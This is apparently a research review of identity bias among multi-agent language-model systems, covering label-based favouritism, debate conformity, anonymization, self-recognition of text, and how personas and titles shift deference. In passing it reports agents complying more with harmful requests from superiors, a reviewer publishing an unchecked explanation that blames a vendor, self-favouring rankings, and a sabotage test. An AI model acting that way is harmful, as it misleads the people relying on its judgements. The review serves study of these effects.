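Each point a player contributes returns only 0.8 points to that player, so each does best individually by keeping everything. But if both contribute everything, each earns 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

The researchers told some models that they were playing with "another AI agent" and others that they were playing with a model that had their own name. The second statement was false, since GPT-4o was playing with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing with Qwen3.

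The effect depended on the instructions. When the prompts told both players to put collective welfare first, all four models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round to a supposed copy. When the prompts told both players to maximise their own points, all four contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more. A selfish player might contribute more because it expects a copy to make the same choice, but that wouldn't explain why the models gave less under the collective instructions.

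These effects mostly faded when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons. The remaining changes were at most 0.5 points with collective instructions and 0.6 with selfish ones, and they went in different directions for different models. Constant reminders of the name may have caused much of the original result. The list of agents and their families also appeared in every round of the voting games.

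### When favouritism has a price

An agent loses nothing by voting or by dividing points between two other agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested whether labels still matter when an agent must give something up to be generous. Chen put agents into small societies, usually of eight, with two groups that had arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. An agent divided ten points between one member of each group. Giving 8 points to its own group and 2 to the other counts as favouritism of 6.

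Twelve of the 15 OpenAI models reacted strongly to a label alone when giving points away took nothing from them, with a typical effect of about 6. The effect fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. On GPT-5.6 Terra, it fell from 9.6 to 2.3. Much of the bias in experiments like the one by Wang and colleagues may therefore come from asking agents to make a choice in which they have nothing to lose.

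This makes it less certain that agents doing real work would divide by label. A coder that passes a job to a weak reviewer because they share a label gets a worse review, which might be enough to deter it. In the voting games, the delay caused by loyalty affected the whole group rather than a single agent.

Once points involved a trade-off, what agents had seen others do mattered more than the label. After ten rounds of play, favouritism rose by about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Chen then replaced the real history with invented ones. Agents favoured their own group after seeing each group favour itself, treated both groups almost equally after seeing even splits, and favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so. The effect sizes vary with prompt wording, especially on smaller models, but all 15 models switched to favouring the other group in the last case.

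Agents in the voting games could read how their peers had voted and why, so copying could turn a slight preference for one's own label into a voting bloc. Copying can't be the only cause, because some agents used the labels before they had seen any other agent do so. In the opening round of one Exclusion game, an agent labelled Nemotron was already planning to coordinate with the other Nemotron agents. Comparing first-round votes with later ones would show how much copying strengthened the preference.

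How an agent has behaved can matter more to other agents than which group it belongs to. Chen had agents choose between a member of their own group who had been stingy to them and an outsider who had been generous. With the labels hidden, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to their own group's member. Showing the labels shifted GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 back towards their own group. Agents that have worked together for a while may therefore rely less on model family than strangers do, if they can remember who did what.

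When they saw only a label, the newest models in the study (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) split the points almost evenly, whether or not sharing meant giving something up. The models that formed camps in the voting games are much smaller, so a team of the latest models might not divide in the same way. But after reading an invented history in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group by more than 5 points, and Opus 5.5 by less than 1. Chen's societies each ran on a single model, so they don't test whether a few smaller agents that vote by label would lead Astra or Sonnet 5.5 to join a camp.

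## Does hiding identities remove the bias?

In the voting games, groups that saw only numbered names didn't split into camps, so hiding the family names removed that bias almost completely. But agents that exchange arguments have other clues to identity. Their prompts usually label which answer was their own, and the style of an answer may show which model wrote it.

### An agent's own answer and a peer's

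In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The most common answer after the last round becomes the group's answer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether agents treat an answer differently when they know it came from a peer. Each agent saw the answer of one other agent in its group. All five agents in a group were copies of the same model, so an agent's own answer was, on average, no more reliable than its peer's.

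Conformity is the share of disagreements in which an agent switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. (An agent can also move to a third answer.) On medical questions from MMLU, agents running Qwen2.5 32B switched to their peer's answer 80% of the time and kept their own 19% of the time.

Switching can be sensible if an agent was unsure to begin with. To separate doubt from bias, Choi and colleagues describe an agent's beliefs with a number α for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After reading the responses, it adds a weight *w*<sub>own</sub> to the answer it gave before and a weight *w*<sub>peer</sub> to the answer its peer gave. Conformity minus obstinacy is then

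Δ = ((α<sub>peer</sub> − α<sub>own</sub>) + (*w*<sub>peer</sub> − *w*<sub>own</sub>)) / *S*,

where α<sub>peer</sub> and α<sub>own</sub> are the agent's earlier beliefs in the two answers, and *S* is the sum of all its beliefs after the update. The first difference reflects what the agent already believed. The second reflects how much more a peer's answer counts because it is a peer's.

Suppose an agent's beliefs are 3 for answer A and 2 for answer B. It says A and its peer says B. If it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and its peer's a weight of 3, its beliefs become 4 for A and 5 for B. It then chooses B with probability 5/9 and A with probability 4/9, so Δ is 1/9. If it didn't know which answer was its own, it might give each a weight of 2. Its beliefs would then be 5 for A and 4 for B, and Δ would be −1/9.

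The Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) is Δ with the labels minus Δ without them, which here is 2/9, or about 0.22. A positive value means the labels push the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative value means they push it towards its own earlier answer. The weights aren't visible in a real model, so Choi and colleagues ran each debate with and without the labels and compared the results.

Response anonymization removes the labels that tell an agent which answer is its own. The standard prompt introduces one answer as the agent's "most recent opinion" and the others as those of "other agents". The anonymized prompt calls them "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order. This requires no retraining. It hides which agent gave each answer, but there were no model names to hide because every agent in a group ran on the same model.

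### Agents mostly defer to their peers

These are the coefficients after the first round of debate:

| Model | GPQA (science) | MMLU (medicine) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
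| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Labels made agents defer to their peers in 18 of the 20 cases. In the other two, both with Mistral 7B, agents leaned towards their own answers. The largest effect was for Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, where removing the labels reduced Δ from 0.608 to 0.024.

The anonymized debates also show roughly how much these numbers vary by chance. Two copies of one model are interchangeable once their answers have no labels, so Δ should average zero, but it ranged from −0.157 to 0.111. Eleven of the 20 coefficients are larger in magnitude than any of these values, and all eleven are positive. Deference to peers is therefore well supported overall, but a single value of 0.08 is weak evidence of it.

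In one debate, an agent running Llama 3.1 8B correctly blamed a baby's diarrhoea on a temporary lack of the enzyme that digests milk sugar, which was answer B. Its peer also argued for a problem with milk sugar but ended with answer A, fructose intolerance. The agent repeated its own case for B, cited the peer's opinion and switched to A. When the prompt didn't show which answer was the agent's own, the agent chose B.

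The coefficient rose in a second round of debate but fell when Choi and colleagues gave agents on Qwen2.5 7B four disagreeing peers instead of one. The drop doesn't show that the agents became more independent. Four opinions outweigh one even if an agent counts them all equally, so the labels may have had less room to increase deference.

### Why accuracy hardly changed

Anonymization left the accuracy of the debates largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues explain this with their model of beliefs. Suppose an agent's beliefs give a weight of 7 to the right answer and 3 to a wrong one. Its peer runs on the same model, so each has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. The agent then updates its beliefs using both answers, and the identity labels affect only how much weight it adds for its own answer and for its peer's. Because the two are equally reliable, 70% of the added weight goes to the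 right answer on average, and the agent's expected belief in that answer stays at 70%.

The model treats each answer as a vote and leaves out anything an agent might learn from the reasoning behind it. It also assumes that the agents are equally good. In a team where one model is much better at medicine, deferring to that model could raise accuracy, and hiding its name could lower it. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it reflects real expertise. They tried agents with different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, but these all ran on one model. Working alone, the doctor and a general assistant were each right about 80% of the time, so the doctor had little extra expertise for the other agents to overlook.

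The paper argues that anonymized debates are more trustworthy even if they aren't more accurate. When Qwen2.5 32B agents debated the medical questions anonymously, they switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's right one only 14.9% less often.

These percentages can exaggerate the benefit because the two rates start from different levels. If harmful switches fell from 40% to 20% of the cases where they were possible, and helpful switches fell from 80% to 60%, harmful switches would have halved while helpful ones dropped by only a quarter. But both rates would have fallen by 20 percentage points, and in a group of identical agents the two kinds of case are equally common, so the debate would lose as many corrections as it avoided errors.

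Choi and colleagues also examined five GPQA questions on which Llama 3.1 8B kept the right answer in the standard debate but lost it in the anonymized one. In four of them, the agent weighed the responses equally and settled on a wrong one. An agent that doesn't know which answer is its own can therefore still be persuaded by a bad argument. Choi and colleagues chose these questions because the agent got them wrong, so they don't show how often this happens.

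### A majority persuades without names

When identities are hidden, an agent can still see how many others hold an opinion. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 openly available models answer questions alone, then showed them seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The peers were unlabelled, labelled as members of the model's own group, or labelled as members of another group. The groups were either two colours, AI and human, or two model families.

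This is how often the models adopted the wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group:

| Peers | Answer straight away | Reason first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

Removing labels that place peers in the model's own group would prevent about 3 errors per 100 answers, but most of the conformity would remain. Removing labels that place peers in another group would increase errors, because the models had been discounting what those peers said. For model-family labels alone, models gave the wrong answer in 16.4% of cases when peers shared their family and 6.9% when peers were labelled "GPT". The 16.4% rate was not significantly different from the rate with unlabelled peers.

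The peers' majority was always wrong, so ignoring it for any reason helped. This resistance to outsiders therefore isn't good judgement, and a model with the same habit might also ignore an outside majority that was right.

A correct peer could even make errors more likely. When a peer from the other group contradicted a wrong majority from the model's own group, the models followed that majority 21.4% of the time. When the correct peer came from the model's own group, it made almost no difference, and the rate was 16.4%. In a mixed team, visible labels could therefore make a model more likely to keep an error after a peer corrects it.

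Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity to unlabelled peers and made the average differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. For a builder worried about errors spreading, this helps more than removing labels. However, the models were small to medium-sized, and the scripted peers couldn't defend or revise their answers.

### When only some of the names disappear

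In a real system, an agent can see a model's name in several places. The password-reset planner might see "Gemma" at the top of a review and again in the orchestrator's summary, so removing the name from only one of them would be partial anonymization.

This can mislead a builder who wants to know whether names matter. Suppose names in the reviews increase an agent's deference by 0.05, while names in the summaries reduce it by 0.05. A test that hides only the names in the summaries would suggest that names reduce deference, and a test that hides both sets would show no effect because the two cancel out. To detect both effects, the builder would have to hide each set separately and then both together.

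In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) looked for such effects in TRUST, a system that scores political statements. Three agents called advocates (one critical, one balanced and one charitable) rate each statement from −2 to 2 on factual argument, respect for others and emotional appeal. Before scoring, they receive notes from a fact-checking model. If their scores differ enough, they see one another's scores and reasons and may revise their own scores. Model names appear in both the fact-checker's notes and the advocates' exchanges.

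Dietrich adapted the IBC to these scores. The size of an advocate's revision counts as positive if the advocate moves towards the average of the other two, and negative if it moves away. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 for factual argument to a statement about the minimum wage, while its peers gave −1 and 0, an average of −0.5. GPT-5.2 then changed its score to −1, which counts as +1. The new score was past the average and as far from it as the old one, so the measure captures the direction of a revision better than it captures agreement.

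The experiment used 30 statements with five runs each. One team ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one on Gemini 2.5 Flash and one on GPT-5.2, while a mixed team had one advocate on each. The effects below are the average with names visible minus the average with names hidden, so a positive number means that visible names increased deference. The last column compares two sets of runs that both showed all the names:

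| Team | Peers' names hidden | All names hidden | Difference attributed to the fact-checker's name | Gap between identical set-ups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | −0.009 | +0.030 | +0.040 | 0.019 |
| Gemini | −0.018 | +0.037 | +0.055 | 0.062 |
| GPT | +0.003 | +0.087 | +0.084 | 0.009 |
| Mixed | +0.003 | −0.031 | −0.034 | 0.037 |

The simplest reading of the near-zero results in the first comparison is that the peers' names hardly mattered. Dietrich instead concludes that hiding only those names conceals a real bias because the two routes cancel each other out. The estimated effects do have opposite signs for Claude and Gemini, but both are positive for GPT. The explanation also doesn't fit the design, because the fact-checker's name stayed visible in both versions of that comparison and so can't have cancelled out any effect of the peers' names.

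The evidence for opposite effects is weak. Dietrich acknowledges that no difference between visible and hidden names reaches two standard errors. For Gemini and the mixed team, two identical set-ups differed by more than the effect attributed to the fact-checker's name. Comparing the two versions that hid the peers' names gives another estimate of that effect: +0.022 for Claude, −0.007 for Gemini, +0.075 for GPT and −0.071 for the mixed team. On this estimate, Gemini's effect changes sign and almost disappears.

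The choice of model had a much clearer effect. With all names hidden, the GPT team still scored 0.566 and the Claude team 0.208. The paper also claims that mixed teams start out less deferential, but the mixed team scored higher than the Claude team in every condition. A builder who wants to hide names still needs to hide them everywhere, since one forgotten header could reveal them, but this experiment doesn't show how much bias that would remove.

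### Recognising a model by its writing

A model's writing style may reveal its identity even when the prompts contain no names. In TRUST, for example, GPT-5.2 repeatedly used the phrase "not verifiable as stated". *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) tested how easy such styles are to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large each analysed 55 political statements five times, with the same instructions and with identity information removed from the prompts.

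Two language models then tried to name the author from a list of the four, first without help and then with 40 labelled examples. Dietrich also trained T5, a small language model with 220 million parameters, on several hundred texts. T5 had a fifth option, "unknown", for texts by Qwen or Llama.

| Classifier | Help | Result | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | About 24% | 25% |
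| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 70.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 examples | 38.7% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 examples | 99.6% | 25% |
| T5, on new statements | Training | 0.978 | 20% |

The figure for T5 is an F1 score, which combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often its attributions are right. A perfect score is 1. T5 was tested on 24 new statements, so it probably hadn't just memorised what each model says about a topic. In a separate test, training on about 440 texts was enough for nearly the same score.

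The paper gives chance as 20% for the language models too, but they had only four options, so chance was 25%. Llama without examples therefore did no better than guessing, on a sample of only about 200 texts. Its result with examples is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 47.3% elsewhere. T5 had seen texts by the same two "unknown" models during training, so the test doesn't show that it could spot a model it had never encountered.

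Without examples, Claude identified 79.1% of its own texts but only 62.2% of GPT's and 43.6% of Mistral's, which Dietrich sees as a sign of self-recognition. But Claude also identified 96.9% of Gemini's texts, so some styles may just be easier to spot than others.

The difference between no examples and 40 examples matters for real teams. An agent that joins an anonymized debate has usually had no training in its peers' styles. But an agent with a long memory might have learned them if it worked with the same models while their names were visible, and hiding the names later wouldn't erase that knowledge.

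Political analyses written from identical instructions are also an easy case for attribution, because the texts had the same format and a low temperature of 0.3 kept each model's style consistent. Short messages, code or text from agents with different personas might be harder to attribute.

### Models and their own text

Recognising one's own output is a special case of recognising a style. It matters when agents review one another's work, because a reviewer running on Gemma could go easier on code it can tell came from Gemma. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could to some extent distinguish their own text from text by people and other models, and that this ability correlated with a preference for their own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues then tested models with different prompts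 and found that they just picked the answer they considered best.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. When the models had to pick a text's author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. When asked whether a text was their own, they averaged 82.1% accuracy on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always saying no.

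The well-known GPT and Claude families had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the models' guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these families. GPT-5 once ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

An anonymous answer may therefore not seem neutral to an agent. The agent might think GPT wrote a well-written answer and trust it more, even if the author was a small Qwen model. Bai and colleagues didn't test whether such guesses affect decisions, but the agent would be making the same mistake as with a false label, even though it saw no label.

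The newest of these studies, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026), explains part of the disagreement. It tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models recognised their own text better when comparing two texts than when judging one alone. Recognition also depended on the kind of text and on whether the prompt presented it as the user's or the model's own earlier message.

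Quality misled the models in every version of the test. A strong model nearly always recognized its own text when the other text came from a much weaker model. But when the other model was stronger, the model being tested did worse than guessing, because it tended to claim the better text. When the models compared two texts, their answers to "which did you write?" and "which is better?" were also closely related.

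But quality doesn't explain everything. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings based on human votes to estimate how well each model would do against an equally capable one. When the models compared two texts in a user message, 21 of 23 estimates were above chance, 17 of them clearly. So some models probably recognise something about their own style. Bai and colleagues gave their models a harder task, with ten candidates or a single text to judge, and would have had trouble detecting a small ability.

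A model may also contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a classifier that read a model's internal activations could tell the model's own news summaries from human ones. Because the comparison was with human writing, the classifier may have detected machine writing in general rather than that model's writing in particular.

### From style to behaviour

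None of this shows that agents in a team act on one another's style. The best evidence that they needn't comes from the voting games. Del Giudice and colleagues found a slight stylistic similarity within model families, but the agents formed camps only when they saw labels. Those agents ran on fairly small models and wrote short messages, so larger models that exchange long arguments might react more. Dietrich's classifiers show that style carries enough information to reveal identity, but not that agents use it when they vote or revise scores.

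The best evidence that style can affect decisions comes from a training experiment. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, then had them rank several models' answers, including their own, to 805 instructions. After training, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by as much as 0.76 places on average, and Qwen3 30B by 0.45. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after most versions of the training.

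The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen's text as its own. After the training, it ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. A model can therefore favour text it has learned to treat as its own, even when another model wrote it. But the training rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing texts in Qwen's style, and it may simply have kept choosing them when the question changed from authorship to quality. The experiment also doesn't show that models without this training favour a style because they recognise it as their own.

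An experiment could test whether style influences agents in an anonymized debate by having a separate model reword each answer in another model's style while keeping the argument the same. If the agents then followed different answers, style would be influencing them. Dietrich suggests the same rewording as one way to hide identity completely. Until such a test finds an effect, rewording is hard to justify as a routine step, because it adds a model call to every message and could change what the message means.

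## How do personas and titles change who is picked and who is believed?

If a developer puts a persona in an agent's name or on its card, other agents can still see it when model names are hidden. They may use it to choose a partner, and they may give that agent's opinions more or less weight because of it.

### Choosing a partner by personality

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had agents choose between partners that differed only in personality. In each trial, one agent, the host, received a task and descriptions of six candidates, picked one and gave a reason. The descriptions used the Big Five, personality traits commonly used in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Five candidates were each high in one trait (5 on a scale of 1 to 5) and moderate in the others (3). The sixth was moderate in all five.

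Each of the five had a strength and a drawback. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts" but can be slow to depart from a plan. The neurotic one notices risks and double-checks its work but can become anxious under pressure. Every prompt also said that all six candidates had the same model, capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost. Names and order changed at random between trials.

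To check the persona descriptions, the researchers had agents fill in a short personality questionnaire in character and write about two workplace situations. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the texts without knowing which persona had written them. Each persona scored high on its own trait in both tests. But the neurotic and conscientious personas overlap, since the judge rated the neurotic persona's texts 6.67 out of 7 for conscientiousness and the conscientious persona's 6.50.

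In 150 trials, hosts with no personality of their own picked different candidates depending on the task. They picked the open candidate in all 30 trials with creative tasks. They picked the conscientious one in 29 of 30 trials for planning, 29 for problem solving, 27 for combining information and 18 for analysis, where they picked the neurotic one 11 times. Cramér's V between task and choice was 0.74, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

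Wang and colleagues then gave the hosts personalities in another 225 trials and tested whether they preferred partners like themselves. The hosts showed no such preference, choosing their own type 25 times (11.1%), compared with 16.7% for random choice.

Random choice is a lenient comparison, though. Each of the five personalities hosted 45 trials, and hosts without a personality had only ever chosen among those five types. If the host's own personality made no difference, 45 of the 225 choices (20%) would have matched it. Conscientious hosts account for about 18 of the 20 missing matches:

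| Candidate chosen | Hosts with no personality | Conscientious hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientious | 103 (68.7%) | 13 (28.9%) |
| Open | 33 (22.0%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Neurotic | 14 (9.3%) | 16 (35.6%) |
| Any other | 0 | 1 (2.2%) |

Conscientious hosts typically reasoned that they could already carry out a plan and needed a partner who had ideas or could spot risks. Across all hosts, the host's own personality was much less closely linked to its choice of partner than the task was (V = 0.23).

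The paper also reports that hosts chose partners whose personalities were further from their own than random choice would produce. This adds little, because any two of the five marked types are equally far apart, at √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, so the distance mostly reflects how often a host chose its own type.

Wang and colleagues think the hosts treated personality as a sign of skill even though the prompt ruled out differences in skill. But the prompt also said the candidates differed in working style, and preferring an organised partner for planning seems reasonable. Nobody knows whether the choices were good, because the chosen partners never did the work.

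The wording may also have mattered as much as the traits, since each personality had only one description. No host chose the agreeable candidate, which was described as "reluctant to voice disagreement even when it might be useful". In human teams, agreeableness correlates at most modestly with performance (0.24 in one meta-analysis and 0.08 in a later one). All the hosts ran on one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may choose differently.

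### The same answer under another persona

Once agents are working together, a persona can change how they receive an opinion. Li, Liu and Feng (2026), in *From Single to Societal*, tested this with five gender personas and four racial ones on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the basic experiment, an agent with a persona met one without, and they had one round to respond to each other. The researchers measured two things:

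- Trustworthiness is the share of cases in which the other agent switches to the persona agent's position.
- Insistence is 1 minus the share of cases in which the persona agent switches to the other agent's position.

The first task used 455 science questions from GPQA, with one agent starting from a right answer and the other from a wrong one. In the second task, one agent tried to change the other's mind about 854 debatable claims, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras. The researchers wrote the opening answers in advance with the same models, so they could change the persona without changing the text.

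Changing the persona moved trustworthiness by 6.7 percentage points on average between the most and least trusted persona, and insistence by 4.7. The extended version of *From Single to Societal* (2025) gives the scores for each persona. These are the trustworthiness scores for race in the persuasion task:

| Model | No persona | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
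| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 66.4% | 77.5% | 76.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3% | 34.6% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% | 79.4% |

White personas were also the least trusted racial group in problem solving on all three models, though by smaller margins. "Man" was the least trusted gender persona in four of the six combinations of task and model, but the most trusted in problem solving on DeepSeek-V3.

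The paper concludes that personas from advantaged groups also insist less, but the detailed scores are mixed. White personas were the least insistent in problem solving on Gemini and DeepSeek, but the most insistent in persuasion on Gemini, at 69.1%.

Agents usually favoured personas like their own. When both agents had personas, those with matching personas switched to their partner's position more often than the average for all pairs in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was race on Gemini in problem solving. The largest difference was for race on Gemini in the persuasion task, where agents switched 46.0% of the time when personas matched and 33.7% on average.

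These biases can affect whether a group gets the right answer. Pairs of GPT-4o agents that reached agreement were right 66.7% of the time when the Black persona started with the right answer and the White persona with the wrong one. Accuracy fell to 57.7% when the personas were swapped. Pairs of Gemini agents showed the same pattern, but it reversed in Gemini groups of four and six, so a builder can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment.

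Li and colleagues argue that the personas were about equally able, because their accuracy without discussion varied little. But on GPT-4o, accuracy varied by 5.0 points between genders, while trustworthiness in problem solving varied by only 1.3. Differences in ability can't explain the trust results, though, because the other agent responded to the same prewritten answer each time. Li and colleagues compare the pattern to public distrust of elites. It could also come from training that tries to prevent prejudice against minorities, but they don't test either explanation.

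### Does a title make others yield?

Job titles suggest authority more directly. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, tested three kinds, using a classification of power from social psychology:

- Formal position: judge, foreman and management.
- Personal respect: supervisor, leader and mentor.
- Expertise: specialist, expert and attorney.

A titled agent and an agent called "General Public" discussed which of two pieces of writing was better, alternating for 12 turns. Their instructions differed only in the name. The researchers mostly chose questions with no correct answer, so that agents wouldn't agree just because one of them was right.

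The General Public agent spoke first. Choi and colleagues compared its choice at turns 1, 4, 8 and 12 with the choice the titled agent made at turn 2. If the two matched in 60% of cases at turn 1 and 70% at turn 4, agreement had risen by 10 points. These are the average rises from turn 1 to turn 4, calculated from the paper's results for each title:

| Model and set of texts | Position | Respect | Expertise |
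| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

The paper concludes that respect and expertise carry more influence than formal position. The rises in agreement support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, whose agents already agreed in most cases at turn 1. Agreement didn't keep rising steadily after turn 4 for either model.

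Agents without titles might also come to agree as they talk, so Choi and colleagues took conversations between two General Public agents and changed only the second speaker's name. On GPT-4o with the FairEval texts, the second speaker's choice matched the first speaker's opening choice 91.3% of the time without a title, but only 53.8% when its name was "Judge". The researchers conclude that authority works mainly because titled agents keep to their position while the others are flexible.

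The study can't fully establish this because it recorded the titled agent's choice only at turn 2. It doesn't show whether that agent kept its choice afterwards, and any rise in agreement means the General Public agent changed its choice. The lower opening agreement suggests titled agents were less ready to follow the first speaker. But DeepSeek R1 didn't show this on Topical-Chat, where opening agreement was 86.7% without a title and 85.0% to 91.7% with one.

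A title also had little influence when the agent holding it was undecided. In the free conversations, titled agents on GPT-4o rated the two texts equally in 12% to 45% of cases, and in those cases the General Public agent usually picked one anyway.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested differences in rank by pairing personas from 14 workplace relationships, such as principal and teacher, on six models. Persuasion succeeded 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points more often when the higher-ranking agent did the persuading. The rate rose from 15.7% to 18.2% on GPT-5 and from 20.5% to 26.6% on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The agents wrote most of their own arguments, so those in senior roles may have argued better as well as receiving more deference.

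Agents also complied with harmful requests slightly more often when the request came from a superior. The difference was 2.0 to 3.7 points.

*EAIR* (2026) kept the message identical across identities, so better arguments can't explain any difference in how they were received. In 480 episodes, a reporter gave a reviewer the same wrong conclusion while identified as a vice-president of engineering with power over the reviewer's staffing, a senior lawyer, an intern or an agent with no label. In the 42 episodes where the reviewer never accessed the records, it always reached a wrong private conclusion, and in 37 of them it also published an explanation that blamed a vendor. These counts combine all the identities, so they are evidence about the harm of not checking the records but not about the effect of a title. A title could be particularly harmful if it leads a reviewer to skip the records.

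### Is an expert persona more often right?

Deferring to an agent called "expert" makes sense only if such agents are right more often. Both *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) and *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describe earlier results on personas as mixed. One of the earlier studies, by Zheng and colleagues (2024), tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit.

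Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They tested 12 personas on six models and found that the effect depended on the task. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

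Mistral 7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician's persona, it began adding up the wrong outcomes and scored 1.5 out of 10.

Expert personas did better when style and format mattered. With a language model scoring the answers, expert personas raised the average score by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues say that the science persona added no knowledge and helped by structuring answers in a way that the model scored higher. An agent reading a peer's well-organised answer could likewise mistake presentation for expertise.

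A persona can still be evidence of how an agent will behave. One model refused 53.2% of the attacks in JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to bypass safety rules, and 70.9% when given a "Safety Monitor" persona. The suspicious security engineer in the password example might raise more objections, although that wouldn't make it better at finding real flaws. Hu and colleagues used fairly small models, so the losses in accuracy may not occur in the strongest current ones.

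Labels can help when they reflect actual performance. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four different models discuss 100 questions from each of five benchmarks and then vote. In one version, they told the team which member had the most expertise on the question:

| Benchmark | Expert not named | Expert named | At least one member right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
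| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Naming the expert raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. Teams that knew who the expert was still fell short of what their members could achieve, by about 24% on Humanity's Last Exam and by between 4% and 7% on the others. The paper reports a shortfall of up to 41.1% for such teams, but that figure comes from teams that didn't know who the expert was.

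These labels were unusually good evidence because the researchers chose the expert separately for each question, based on which models had performed best on it, whereas a real team has only results from earlier tasks.

Even a true label can have too little influence. In another task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and one agent, the expert, had information from NASA's ranking. The average team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when nobody named the expert, and 82% larger when the researchers did. The other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams that deferred more to the expert tended to do better, although this correlation doesn't prove that deference was the cause.

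Agents' tendency to compromise can also protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the ranking, the result hardly got worse. Instructions that make agents defer more could therefore give more influence to both a real expert and a saboteur with a convincing title.

### When a title settles a choice and when it misleads

A title is useful when the group mainly needs someone to decide. Suppose the agents building the password-reset page can't agree on whether the link should expire after 30 or 60 minutes. If both are acceptable, a rule that the lead architect decides ends the discussion, and the title serves only to break the tie.

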